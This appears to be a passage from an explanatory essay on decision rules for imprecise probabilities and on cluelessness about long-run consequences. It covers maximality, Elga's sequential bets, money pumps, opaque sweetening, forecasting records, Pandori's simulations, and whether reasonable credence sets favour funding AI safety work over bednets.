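| Rule | S, K or doing nothing | S, O or H | The six gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | S, K | S, O, H | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Maximality | S, K | S, O, H | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| E-admissibility | S, K | S, O | 1, 2, 3 |
| Γ-maximin | K | H | 5 |
| Hurwicz | S | S | 3 |
| Minimax regret | S | S | 5 |

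Troffaes proves that part of this pattern is general. Maximality permits every option that E-admissibility permits, and interval dominance permits every option that maximality permits. Maximality also permits whatever Γ-maximin chooses. It permits whatever minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule choose too, as long as the set of functions includes its own edges. A funder who accepts maximality can therefore use any of these last three rules to choose between S and K without violating maximality, but can't claim that maximality required the result.

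The rules also respond differently to evidence. As a representor narrows, interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options or fewer. The other three rules usually select a single option even in complete ignorance, so a firm recommendation from them doesn't show that the evidence is good. Enough evidence can bring all six rules into agreement. In the earlier example, if a pilot study raises the lowest expected value of S to 24, they all rank S above K.

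### Mogensen's case for maximality

Mogensen argues that nobody has good grounds to dismiss maximality, though he doesn't claim that it is the only correct rule. He starts with a requirement he finds compelling, to prefer A to B when every function favours A. Maximality adds no other preferences. When the functions disagree about S and K, the funder prefers neither and does not regard them as equally good. Maximality, in words Mogensen quotes from Bradley and the philosopher Katie Steele, "does not contrive a preference between incommensurable options where there is none".

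Γ-maximin makes the funder strictly prefer K to S, even though S has the higher expected value on every probability function with p above 0.525. Mogensen points out that any other rule that builds its choices from pairwise preferences based on expected values must also, at some point, lead to a preference for an option that part of the representor does not favour. He compares maximality to supervaluationism, a theory of vague language on which a vague sentence is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. Likewise, under maximality the funder ranks S above K only if S has the higher expected value on every acceptable way of making the funder's beliefs precise.

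He considers H-type cases the main fault of maximality, because the rule can permit an option that would be a mistake whichever function the person adopted. This is easier to accept on Bradley's account of permission, in which a rule for imprecise credences may only be able to identify options that a person can justifiably reject. The remaining options are not all good, and may not even be comparable with one another. On that reading, H is permitted, but not recommended, because no single alternative is better under every function. This is a fair defence of maximality as a first filter, but the funder already has enough information to see that H is never best, and E-admissibility uses that information.

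One of Mogensen's two objections to E-admissibility is that it forbids the common choices in Ellsberg's urn (red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow"), because no single probability function strictly favours both. This objection is not persuasive, because Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, and both rules permit each Ellsberg choice taken separately. Even if someone had to choose the two bets as a package, a function that gives black a probability of exactly 1/3 would rank the usual package equal to all the others, which is enough to make it E-admissible.

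His other objection is that E-admissibility can't be reduced to preferences between pairs. The rule permits H when the only alternative is S, because H is better when p is below 0.495, and it also permits H when the only alternative is O. When all three are available, it excludes H. Mogensen thinks a preference between two options should not depend on a third. Schervish and colleagues see this feature as a strength, since comparing options two at a time can't show that, for every value of p, either S or O is better than H. Their view fits the funder's problem better, because adding O to a menu of S and H gives the funder a better option in exactly the cases where H used to be best.

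Maximality also has trouble with sequences of choices, as Adam Elga showed in 2010. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a person has no idea of a coin's bias and is about to be offered two bets, one after the other. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5. But each bet on its own has an expected value anywhere from −10 to +15, so a person who considers them separately may refuse both. Mogensen accepts that maximality, applied to each choice in turn, permits this. He says we could call the person irrational only if we denied that a sequence of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is. E-admissibility has the same problem.

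Γ-maximin avoids refusing both bets if the person plans ahead. If they refused A, they would also refuse B, whose worst expected value is −10, and end up with 0. If they accepted A, they would also accept B, because the two together are worth a sure 5 and A alone could be worth −10. They should therefore accept A. Elga originally argued that no rule for imprecise credences could forbid refusing both bets, but he published a correction after others pointed out this counterexample. Bradley and Steele instead defend rules that merely permit refusing both. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that any theory on which some options are incomparable faces similar puzzles, so this one is no special objection to representing beliefs by sets.

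Mogensen does not find Γ-maximin attractive, even though it avoids Elga's problem. He accepts that a rational person may be as pessimistic as the rule requires, but denies that they must be. Γ-maximin can also require a person to pay to avoid free information in situations where maximality would only permit it.

Bradley gives a simple case in which Γ-maximin is hard to follow. Suppose a person knows nothing about whether some proposition X is true. Option a pays £10 if X is true and nothing otherwise, while option b pays £2 if X is true and £8 otherwise. Γ-maximin selects b, because the worst case is £2 for b and £0 for a. Now suppose the person must choose before a fair coin toss. On tails, the chosen option pays out as before. On heads, the person gets £6 if X is false and nothing otherwise, whichever option they chose. The choice affects the payout only on tails, and Γ-maximin would select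 b if the person knew the coin had landed tails. But before the toss, the worst expected value is £3 for a and £1 for b, so Γ-maximin selects a.

Mogensen concludes that each rival is better than maximality in some respect and none is better overall. Since we can't rule maximality out, he thinks we should avoid conclusions that conflict with it, such as that the funder must prefer S to K. Critics reply that the rule lets a single function block a preference that all the others support, and *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* proposes replacing its all-or-nothing test with a graded one. In the funder's case, though, more than a few functions disagree with the rest. Those with p from 0.45 to 0.525 favour K and those with p from 0.525 to 0.65 favour S, so a graded rule would need some way of weighing one group against the other.

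## Why not settle on a best guess?

A funder who settled on p = 0.55 would not need any of these rules. They would value S at 10 and K at 5, and fund S. Some critics of imprecise credences argue that a rational person's beliefs must be precise in this way. Others argue that preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. Maximality leaves preferences incomplete whenever one option has the higher expected value on some functions in a representor and the lower on others, so an argument for completeness is also an argument against combining a set of probabilities with maximality.

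### Having to choose anyway

The simplest argument for settling on a best guess is that a funder has to do something with the money, even if that means leaving it in the bank, and their choice seems to reveal which option they think is better. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares similarly argues that people eventually have to turn their uncertainty into an action, however vague their intuitions are.

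DiGiovanni replies that people can choose for reasons other than an option's total consequences. The funder might pick K because it helps people who are suffering now, or to keep a promise, and still have no view on whether S or K does more good overall. The funder could even toss a coin, and choosing S because it won the toss wouldn't show that they put p above 0.525.

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if they were maximizing expected utility under a single probability function. This seems to support the argument from choice, but as DiGiovanni points out, that function need not describe what the person believes. The theorem also assumes completeness as an axiom, so it can't be used against someone who doubts that preferences must be complete.

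If forced to give a single number, the funder might say 0.55. DiGiovanni accepts that 0.55 may be better than any other single number, but denies that this makes it better than a range. The funder can treat the hunch as one more piece of evidence and update every function on it, but some functions may still favour S and others K afterwards. How much the hunch should change the functions depends on how often such hunches are right.

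### A precise credence that is easily moved

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis agrees with Mogensen that it is too glib to make up numbers for the far future and move on, but objects to the moving on rather than the numbers. Lewis compares donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, with donating to Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The bednets clearly do more good at first, but the total effect depends on whether saving children makes the population larger or smaller, and on what that does to economic growth, science and social stability. These effects are unlikely to cancel out and probably matter more than the immediate ones. Lewis would still give a precise best guess about them, but would admit that it is fragile, meaning that more thought or evidence could easily change it.

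Some credences are resilient, meaning that more research would not change them. Donating now rather than a second later may change which children are conceived, and so change the whole future, but no amount of research could show which is better. Lewis therefore ignores such effects. It is also very hard to know whether economic growth in poor countries is good in the long run, but an hour or a decade of thought would probably change the answer, so the question deserves much more attention than it gets.

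Suppose the funder's credence of 0.55 is fragile, and a month of research would move it to 0.45 or 0.65 with equal probability. Without the research, the funder chooses S, which is worth 10. With the research, the funder would choose S (worth 30) at 0.65 and K (worth 5) at 0.45. The average is 17.5, so the research is worth up to 7.5. If the credence were resilient, the research would be worth nothing and the funder should support S immediately. On this account, feeling clueless is often a sign that thinking more would be better than acting.

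Lewis and DiGiovanni disagree most clearly about someone who expects to stay torn however long they think. Lewis suggests being roughly indifferent if the question turns out to be hopeless. DiGiovanni thinks such a person should suspend judgment, and that research into the easier parts of a question may not help if the answer also depends on the harder parts. Mild sweetening, which adds a small bonus to one option, distinguishes the two attitudes because it would sway only the indifferent person.

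Lewis also objects that imprecise credences can make people unable to learn. Even if several studies and then a systematic review all found that bednets increase population growth, a representor could still include a function that gives such studies little weight and keeps the probability below 0.5. Removing that function just because it barely responds to the evidence looks ad hoc. People also have little insight into which set of functions describes their beliefs, yet adding one function can change the recommendation under maximality. Lewis admits that precise estimates have a similar problem, but a milder one, since a small change in the weights usually changes an expected value only slightly. These are good reasons to be careful about which functions go into a set, but they don't show that the evidence supports 0.55 over 0.5.

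### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) accepts that imprecise credences are initially appealing. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems natural to assign a probability of 10% to 80% to the next object being toothpaste, and strange to insist on 54%. He objects that nobody has given a plausible account of how such a range should guide choices.

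He designed his two bets, which came up earlier as a problem for maximality, to show this. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow (H) and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 otherwise, so taking both guarantees $5. The person offered the bets knows that B will follow A, cares only about money, and will not change their mind about H in between.

If q is the person's credence in H, the expected values in dollars are:

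A = 15 − 25q  
B = 25q − 10

Someone with a precise credence q refuses bet A only if q is at least 0.6 and bet B only if q is at most 0.4, so they never refuse both. If their credence instead runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Both ranges include 0, so maximality lets them refuse A and then B, which Elga considers plainly irrational.

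One could prevent this by treating the range as if it were its midpoint, 45%. But then the evidence would fix the value of a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which seems as strange as fixing the credence itself.

Later in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga considers rules that link the two choices. Refusing A might narrow the person's credence to between 60% and 80%, so they must accept B. But refusing a bet is no evidence about rain. If choices worked this way, someone free to wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

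Alternatively, the person might refuse A as part of a plan to accept B, or a rule might forbid refusing both while permitting each refusal separately. Elga answers both proposals with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has already refused A and is now offered B. In the other, she is offered only B. Her beliefs and the amounts she could win or lose are the same in both, so Elga thinks B can't be compulsory in one and optional in the other. If breaking a plan costs Sally nothing, he says, a rule against doing so is groundless.

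Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga's argument falls short. The most direct answer is that someone who knows both bets are coming has four plans to choose from: A only, B only, both or neither. Taking both beats taking neither by $5 under every function, so maximality excludes taking neither without requiring a precise credence. But the person still has to carry out the plan. If they refuse A and then consider B on its own, maximality allows them to refuse B too. To prevent this, their refusal of A has to affect their choice about B, and Elga's case of Sally is meant to rule that out.

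### Money pumps

The same disagreement arises when someone with incomplete preferences is offered a series of trades. Suppose the funder has agreed to support S-plus, which is S with a guaranteed extra benefit of 1. Someone offers to let the funder cancel the agreement and do nothing. S-plus and doing nothing are incomparable, so maximality permits the trade. The funder is then offered S in place of doing nothing, and maximality permits that too. The funder ends up with S, which is worse than S-plus by 1 under every function. Each further round could take away another 1, until S had lost about 30 and was no longer better than doing nothing under any function.

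Philosophers call this a money pump. A funder with a precise credence of 0.55 would avoid it, because they would value S-plus at 11 and refuse to swap it for nothing.

Maximality permits the losing trades but does not require them. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, note that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences, in which someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. DiGiovanni rejects one of these assumptions, decision-tree separability, which holds that what a person may rationally choose at any point depends only on the options still ahead of them, not on those they have already turned down.

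Without separability, the funder can adopt a policy of never ending up with something worse, under every function, than something they could have had. After giving up S-plus, they may do nothing but may not accept S. The policy also works for Elga's bets, since anyone who has refused A must then accept B. The drawback is that two funders with the same beliefs and options may have to choose differently because one of them previously turned down S-plus.

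DiGiovanni finds separability much less plausible than the principle that a preference between two options needs support from their expected consequences. This is reasonable for someone who already accepts incomparability, because only their past choices can then keep a series of individually permitted trades from ending badly. The money pump also doesn't help the funder choose a value for p, since any single number from 0.45 to 0.65 would protect them equally well.

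### Opaque sweetening

Another argument is that people should defer to what they would prefer if they knew more. It comes from a puzzle about mild sweetening in Hare's *Take the sugar*. *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents the puzzle with two holidays, A and B, in closed boxes. You have no preference between the holidays, and an extra $20 would not change that. A fair coin has been tossed. If it landed heads, A is in the larger box and B is in the regular one, and if it landed tails, they are the other way round. Someone then adds $20 to the larger box, and you have to choose a box without knowing how the coin landed.

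It seems obvious that you should take the larger box, because each box gives you an even chance of either holiday and the larger one also contains $20. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* calls this reasoning prospectism because it compares the options' prospects, or the probabilities of their possible outcomes. Hare cautiously favours it.

The argument from deference reaches a different conclusion:

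1. If the coin landed heads, you are choosing between A plus $20 and B, and you have no preference.
2. If it landed tails, you are choosing between B plus $20 and A, and again you have no preference.
3. So you already know that you would have no preference if you learned how the coin landed.
4. You may defer to a version of yourself who has the same tastes but knows more.
5. So you may have no preference now.

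Complete preferences avoid this conflict. For instance, if you thought the two holidays were exactly equally good, the $20 would make you prefer the larger box whichever way the coin landed. Opponents therefore see the puzzle as a reason to reject incomparability.

The funder can face a similar choice. Suppose a coin toss assigns S to one box and doing nothing to the other, and someone adds a benefit of 1 to the larger box. The larger box then has an expected value exactly 1 higher under every credence function, so maximality requires the funder to prefer it. But once the funder learns how the coin landed, they are comparing either S plus the benefit of 1 with doing nothing, or the benefit of 1 alone with S, and the options in both pairs are incomparable. Maximality therefore gives the funder a preference that they know they would lose by learning more.

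Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, build a stronger argument on a weaker principle. Negative Dominance says that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that a slightly improved artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. Two people face these lotteries, decided by the same coin toss:

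| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | First person an artist, second a banker | First person a banker, second an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both artists, with slightly improved lives | Both bankers |

Every outcome of Lottery 1 is incomparable with every outcome of Lottery 2, so Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 is not better. But both lotteries give each person an even chance of being an artist or a banker, and the artist's life is better in Lottery 2. So Lottery 2 is better for each person, which seems to make it better overall. The contradiction disappears if the artist's and banker's lives are comparable.

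Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge that one could reject a principle instead. They think defenders of incomparability would most naturally give up Negative Dominance, especially those who see incomparability as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. Maximality treats incomparability this way, because each function in a representor ranks all the options.

Francis and Gustafsson give a case that makes Negative Dominance easier to reject. One job offers $160,000 a year and 35 days' holiday. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone could reasonably prefer the first job because it is better on average in both respects, even if they didn't prefer it to either of the other packages. They also show that deference can go wrong. Suppose one ticket pays a bonus on heads and another pays the same bonus on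 tails. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you know you won't be after the toss.

The argument about artists and bankers also applies less directly to imprecise credences. The funder can easily compare the possible outcomes of S, +100 and −100. The projects are incomparable only because the probabilities are imprecise. A fully informed funder would know whether S works and so would have a preference. The deference argument requires the actual funder to defer to someone who knows how the coin landed but still doesn't know whether S works.

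DiGiovanni answers that principles of deference aren't about the expected consequences of either option and don't show which is better or why, so they give an altruist no reason to choose S over K. That is true, but a conflict between plausible principles is a problem even if it doesn't show how to rank the options. A more complete answer is that someone who accepts maximality gives up deference in cases like the two boxes, and has a reason to, because the larger box is better under every function.

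Dilation, in which learning something widens the set, creates a similar problem. In White's painted coin example, looking at the coin widens the funder's credence in heads from 0.5 to either 0.45–0.65 or 0.35–0.55. If a ticket costs 46 and pays 100 if the coin landed heads, then before looking, the funder values it at 4 more than its price under every function in the set. After looking, the difference ranges from −1 to +19 or from −11 to +9. The funder wants to buy the ticket now but knows that, whatever they see when they look, they will then have no preference between buying it and not buying it.

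A funder who followed Γ-maximin would then refuse the ticket in both cases, so they would pay up to 4 not to look. Someone who maximizes expected value with a precise credence would never pay to avoid free information. A funder with imprecise credences can avoid the loss by deciding before looking that they will buy the ticket and keeping to that decision, but this again means rejecting separability. Dilation is a drawback of imprecise credences, but this example is unusual because the coin's markings tie a well-understood chance to a question the funder knows little about.

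### Do best guesses work better in practice?

If precise guesses about difficult questions are right more often than chance, they contain some information, and refusing to use it could lead to worse decisions. Lewis defends best guesses this way, drawing partly on experience with the forecasting site Good Judgment Open. In December 2017 the site asked whether any EU country besides the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of the 27 countries and guessed 10%, and none of them scheduled one.

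Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible answer. Lewis's score on this question was 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, while a guess of 50% would have scored 0.5. Lewis's average score across all forecasts was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. If someone's representor had included a probability above 50% for a referendum, they could not have said that betting against one at even odds was better than not betting.

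Nobody can check forecasts about the very long run, but Lewis argues that the reasoning is similar to short-term forecasting, where forecasters also have to draw uncertain conclusions from weak evidence. In early 2019, for example, they had to decide how much anonymous reports of President Trump's displeasure should change their estimate of the chance that Mick Mulvaney would last the year as White House chief of staff.

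DiGiovanni replies that an imprecise credence is different from a random guess. Someone with a range of 2% to 30% for the referendum would also have bet against it at even odds. The forecasting record may show that ranges should be fairly narrow in geopolitics, but it is unclear how much of this skill carries over to a world with superintelligent AI. Small uncertainties also compound. If a project's value is the product of five factors, each known only to within a factor of two, the highest estimate is 32 times the lowest. DiGiovanni also knows of no evidence that forecasters benefit from unlimited precision, whereas Greaves and MacAskill assume a risk reduction of one chance in 100,000.

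Two essays from 2026 renewed the case for acting on best guesses: one by Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, and *The Learning Trap* by the software engineer Dan Pandori. Both were among the 76 entries in that year's Cluelessness Critiques Competition. The judges (Mogensen, DiGiovanni and the researcher Jesse Clifton) saw some promise in the winning essays but said their minds had not changed significantly.

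#### Dickens on ordinary decisions

DiGiovanni argues that unawareness makes any precise estimate of an action's total consequences arbitrary. Unawareness means not having thought of some possible outcomes, or grasping them only in coarse outline. Dickens objects that this argument would also undermine ordinary decisions, such as eating a sandwich, which people do even though nobody can list every way it might kill them.

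DiGiovanni explains that we understand how sandwiches affect the body and have a long record of eating them safely. Dickens replies that unawareness concerns whatever our understanding leaves out, so our understanding cannot put a limit on it. Dickens also argues that this particular sandwich is new too, and that if past experience is still useful for judging it, weaker evidence from the past should have some value for judging the far future. Dickens places dice rolls, elections and the distant future on a single scale of predictability, with no point at which forecasting suddenly becomes impossible.

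This is a good objection to treating the far future as a completely separate category, but DiGiovanni doesn't need a sharp division. In his view, two options become incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. A gradual loss of predictability can produce that result, just as gradually widening the range for S eventually extends it below 0.5.

Dickens also argues that people can have good reasons they can't state. For example, mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. But later proofs show whether their intuitions were reliable, and we can't check judgments about the far future this way. Dickens hopes that theory will eventually help, and imagines a large grid running Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells that switch on and off. Dickens suspects that someone who sees only a small square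 of the grid could predict better than chance whether the whole grid contains more of one pattern than another. However, Dickens assumes that the cells outside the square are random, which supplies the kind of precise probabilities that DiGiovanni says we lack.

Finally, Dickens thinks it is reasonable to assume that unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Suppose Alice has two hidden piles, and you have weak reasons for thinking the left is heavier and weak reasons for thinking the right is. Dickens would treat them as balanced in expectation. If Alice then took a pebble from the left pile, Dickens would lean towards thinking that pile was heavier, because a random draw is more likely to come from the heavier pile. One reader replied that this new evidence might outweigh everything known before. A fairer test would be a light wind blowing a little dust from one pile to the other. The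 dust should decide which pile you think is heavier only if the earlier reasons balanced exactly, which is the point in dispute.

#### Pandori's simulation

Pandori tested the practical argument with simulated agents. Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote the essay and designed and coded the simulations. Pandori chose the line of argument, reviewed the code and reproduced the results.

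In the first simulation, agents repeatedly choose between ten interventions and a safe option worth 0. Each intervention's true value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half are harmful. Choosing an intervention gives the agent noisy feedback about its value. The simulation has 300 runs of 500 steps each.

One agent has precise credences. Two others have the same imprecise credences, with starting estimates of the interventions' average value ranging from −1.5 to +1.5. The "defaulter" acts only when an intervention's worst-case estimate is above 0. The "free-picker" chooses at random among the options its credences do not exclude. A fourth agent ignores the evidence and picks interventions at random.

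The precise agent earned an average of about 661 and the free-picker about 670, a difference small enough that different random numbers in the simulation could reverse it. The random agent earned close to 0. The defaulter earned exactly 0 because it never acted in any of the 300 runs. Its worst-case estimates started below 0, and it could not improve them without acting. The free-picker began with eleven permissible options and had fewer than two on average by step 100. The pattern was the same when the average intervention was harmful and the feedback was noisier.

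These results support trying things and learning from them, but they show no advantage for precise credences. The second simulation shows none either. It removes the feedback and offers a single choice between two actions with equal and opposite values. Over 200,000 draws, a precise best guess and a coin flip both averaged 0.001, indistinguishable from the 0 for abstaining. The simulation guarantees this result by making the best guess independent of the truth, but Lewis would deny that real guesses are independent of it.

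The third model is meant to show that exploration can be worthwhile even with imprecise credences. A familiar activity is worth 1 per step. An unfamiliar one is worth 2 per step with probability p, and otherwise causes a single loss of 50, after which the agent returns to the familiar activity. The longer the agent has to benefit from what it learns, the lower p can be:

| Number of steps | Lowest p at which exploring is better |
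|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.09 |

If the agent's credence in success ranges from 0.15 to 0.9 and there are 500 steps, exploring is better under every credence function in the set. Under maximality, the agent should therefore explore, even without a best guess.

DiGiovanni objects that nobody knows how long the real horizon is. In the model, if an agent puts p as low as 0.15, exploring is better only when the horizon is at least about 290 steps. If the agent's representor also includes a horizon of 250 steps, exploring and abstaining are incomparable again. They are also incomparable at 500 steps if the loss could be 100 instead of 50. DiGiovanni says that assuming an infinite horizon would not help, because it would allow unlimited harms as well as unlimited benefits.

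He also points out that exploring may reveal some new considerations without revealing all the ones that determine whether an action does more good than harm. In the model, by contrast, trying the unfamiliar activity once reveals everything relevant. DiGiovanni claims that impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer any option, so he never recommended doing nothing by default. He says other values can still guide the choice.

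Pandori accepted that DiGiovanni does not strongly favour inaction and described the remaining disagreement as empirical. It concerns how little people know about the long-term effects of their actions and how much they can learn by acting. Pandori would take poor short- and medium-term predictions as evidence for DiGiovanni's view, and asked what DiGiovanni would accept as evidence against it.

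## Would any reasonable set of probabilities still favour AI safety work?

The worry about long-run effects predates the exchange between Pandori and DiGiovanni. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people who judge acts by their consequences are clueless, because most of the consequences are in a future nobody can foresee. Mogensen illustrates this with Johann Kühberger, a musician at Passau cathedral, who said he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys.

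*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) explains why even trivial acts have large effects. Stopping to help an old lady across the road delays other travellers by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a different child that day as a result, and everything that child does is then an effect of helping. Such effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, their total will be about 80 away from zero on average.

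Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another, but one act can still have higher expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to the better child and walking on to the worse one, or the reverse, and there is no reason to think either more likely. If both possibilities get the same credence, they cancel out, and helping has the higher expected value because it benefits the old lady.

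Lenman objects that this treats possibilities as equally likely for lack of evidence, a principle that gives conflicting answers in cases like the cube factory. Greaves thinks the principle is much less of a problem here. Without it, nobody could criticise someone who was 90% sure that helping leads to the worse child but admitted having no reason to think so. But the principle doesn't apply to what Greaves calls complex cases, in which people have reasons on both sides and can't tell how to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

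### Mogensen's argument about two charities

Giving to charity is a complex case. Mogensen's example is the one that Lewis later took up, a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-A-Wish. His argument has three premises:

1. On any reasonable probability function, nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their possible long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and conflicting that a rational person's representor includes at least one function on which Make-A-Wish does more good.
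3. Maximality is the correct rule for choosing between them.

It follows that an impartial altruist does not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. They don't prefer Make-A-Wish either.

A rough calculation illustrates the first premise. Mogensen cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that bednets save a young child's life for a little under $4,500. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, raising the probability of extinction by one in 10¹⁴, a change too small for any study to detect, would lose one life in expectation, as many as a donation of that size saves.

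Mogensen supports the second premise with research on population. The Gates Foundation holds that saving children makes the population smaller, because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. Many studies find that the drop in births offsets the deaths averted, while others find that it offsets only some of them. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good. It would put more strain on the environment but would probably produce more inventions, and either effect could change the risk of extinction.

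Mogensen admits that he can't prove a rational person's credences must be spread this widely, because there is no accepted theory of how wide a representor should be. White considered the rule that it should include every objective chance compatible with the evidence. Joyce rejected this rule with a counterexample similar to the two urns described earlier, in which the chance is unknown but the right credence is exactly 0.5. Mogensen therefore appeals to an intuition that he thinks enough people share to put the burden of proof on those who disagree.

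Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, thinks this understates the uncertainty because it leaves out important considerations that nobody has thought of yet, and what alien civilisations might do with the parts of space that humans don't settle. Buhler also complains that Mogensen is still inclined to believe effective altruists' usual priority rankings without saying what justifies this. The complaint is fair, though Mogensen says openly that he can't defend the rankings.

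Mogensen expects the argument to extend to AI. He sees no good evidence that efforts to reduce extinction risk work, and little prospect of getting any, because the results would take too long to observe. People therefore have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record where they can be checked. He presents this as a reason for scepticism and says the question needs more study. But AI safety work is an attempt to reduce extinction risk, whereas bednets affect it only as a side effect. Someone with no view on whether bednets raise or lower the risk might still have a reason to think safety work lowers it.

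### How little the work would have to achieve

Greaves and MacAskill take no position on whether credences should be imprecise, but they doubt that any plausible amount of imprecision would undermine their case. For example, they don't think a reasonable set of probability functions would include even one on which AI safety work saves only 0.001 lives per $100. They concede that this is less clear than the corresponding claim about a single credence.

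At that rate, $1 billion saves 10,000 lives. With the 10¹⁵ future lives that Greaves and MacAskill assumed in their 2019 draft, $1 billion spent on AI safety would save as many if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by only 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion. Their own estimate of the reduction was a million times larger. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, a reduction of 10⁻¹¹ would remove one billionth of the risk. With 10²⁴ future lives, the reduction would only have to be 10⁻²⁰.

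It is hard to see what evidence could lead someone to expect a benefit that small and no smaller, so the reply is convincing if the only doubt is about how much the work helps. But a tiny net benefit can also come from large effects in opposite directions. Suppose $1 billion either lowers the risk by 10⁻⁵ or raises it by 10⁻⁵. If the probability that it lowers the risk is 0.5000005, the net reduction is 10⁻¹¹. A representor that includes every probability from 0.45 to 0.65 will contain that value even though nothing singles it out, along with probabilities below 0.5, which imply that the work raises the risk on average.

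The reply also falls short because ruling out the figure of 0.001 lives does not show that safety work does better than bednets under every function. Spending $100 on bednets saves 0.025 lives, which is far more. With 10¹⁵ future lives, the smallest reduction in the set would have to be more than 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even then, safety work would beat only the near-term benefits of bednets. Greaves and MacAskill allow that distributing bednets could be the best way to improve the far future, though they think it unlikely. Maximality compares total effects, so a donor choosing between the two would also have to consider that possibility.

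### Why the sign matters more than the size

The table compares three possible representors, again assuming 10¹⁵ future lives. As in Greaves and MacAskill, the alternative to spending the money well is wasting it.

| Effect of $1 billion on the risk | Lives saved per $100 | Better than wasting the money under every function? | Above the bednet benchmark under every function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100 to 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
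| Lowers it by 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 to 1,000 | Yes | No |
| Anything from raising it by 10⁻¹¹ to lowering it by 10⁻⁵ | −0.001 to 1,000 | No | No |

In the second row, the benefit is a million times larger under the most optimistic function than under the most pessimistic one, and safety work is still better than doing nothing. The third row adds a very small possible harm, and under maximality safety work is no longer preferred to doing nothing. The possible benefit is still a million times larger than the possible harm, but the two can't be traded off without assigning weights to the functions.

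A larger future doesn't help. Suppose the spending lowers the risk by b with probability q, and otherwise raises it by h. With V future lives, the expected number of lives saved is

V × [qb − (1 − q)h]

This is positive exactly when q is greater than h ÷ (b + h). If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, q has to be above one half, and if it is three times as large, above three quarters. V does not appear in the condition, so moving from 10¹⁵ lives to 10²⁴ increases the possible benefit and the possible harm alike, without making it any clearer whether the work does good.

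MacAskill's change of mind shows the difference between doubting the size of the benefit and doubting its sign. In *Ask Me Anything!*, an online question session, MacAskill (2019) said he had lowered his estimate of existential risk this century from about 20% to less than 1%, which makes safety work less valuable. He still considered AI work "ultra-important", because society does far too little about a risk of either size, although he thought some other long-term projects had become more competitive. He had also become much more sceptical that anyone understands how to influence the long-run future, and thought it more likely than before that effective altruists in 50 years would consider those of 2019 badly mistaken. If they are badly mistaken about how to influence the future, safety work could do harm.

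Greaves and MacAskill suggest that if no current project clearly improves the far future, a donor could pay for research into which projects would. Such research can be worth funding even when probabilities are imprecise. Suppose a study costing 10 would show for certain whether project S lowers the risk or backfires, and funders would then support S only if it lowers the risk. If the probability p that S lowers the risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65, the study is worth 100p − 10, which is between 35 and 55. It is therefore better than doing nothing under every probability function in the set, although S itself is not. But such a conclusive study would be hard to get, and one that found only some of the ways S might backfire could make funders more confident in supporting a harmful project.

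### Jane's job offer

In the same session, MacAskill applied imprecise credences to a career decision. Jane is considering a job on the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Her credence that taking it would speed up AI development rather than slow it down runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and she is confident that speeding it up would be bad. Taking the job is therefore good under some of her probability functions and bad under others, so E-admissibility and maximality both permit her to take it or turn it down. MacAskill thought that anyone who combined imprecise credences, a permissive rule and a focus on the far future would find almost every serious option permissible.

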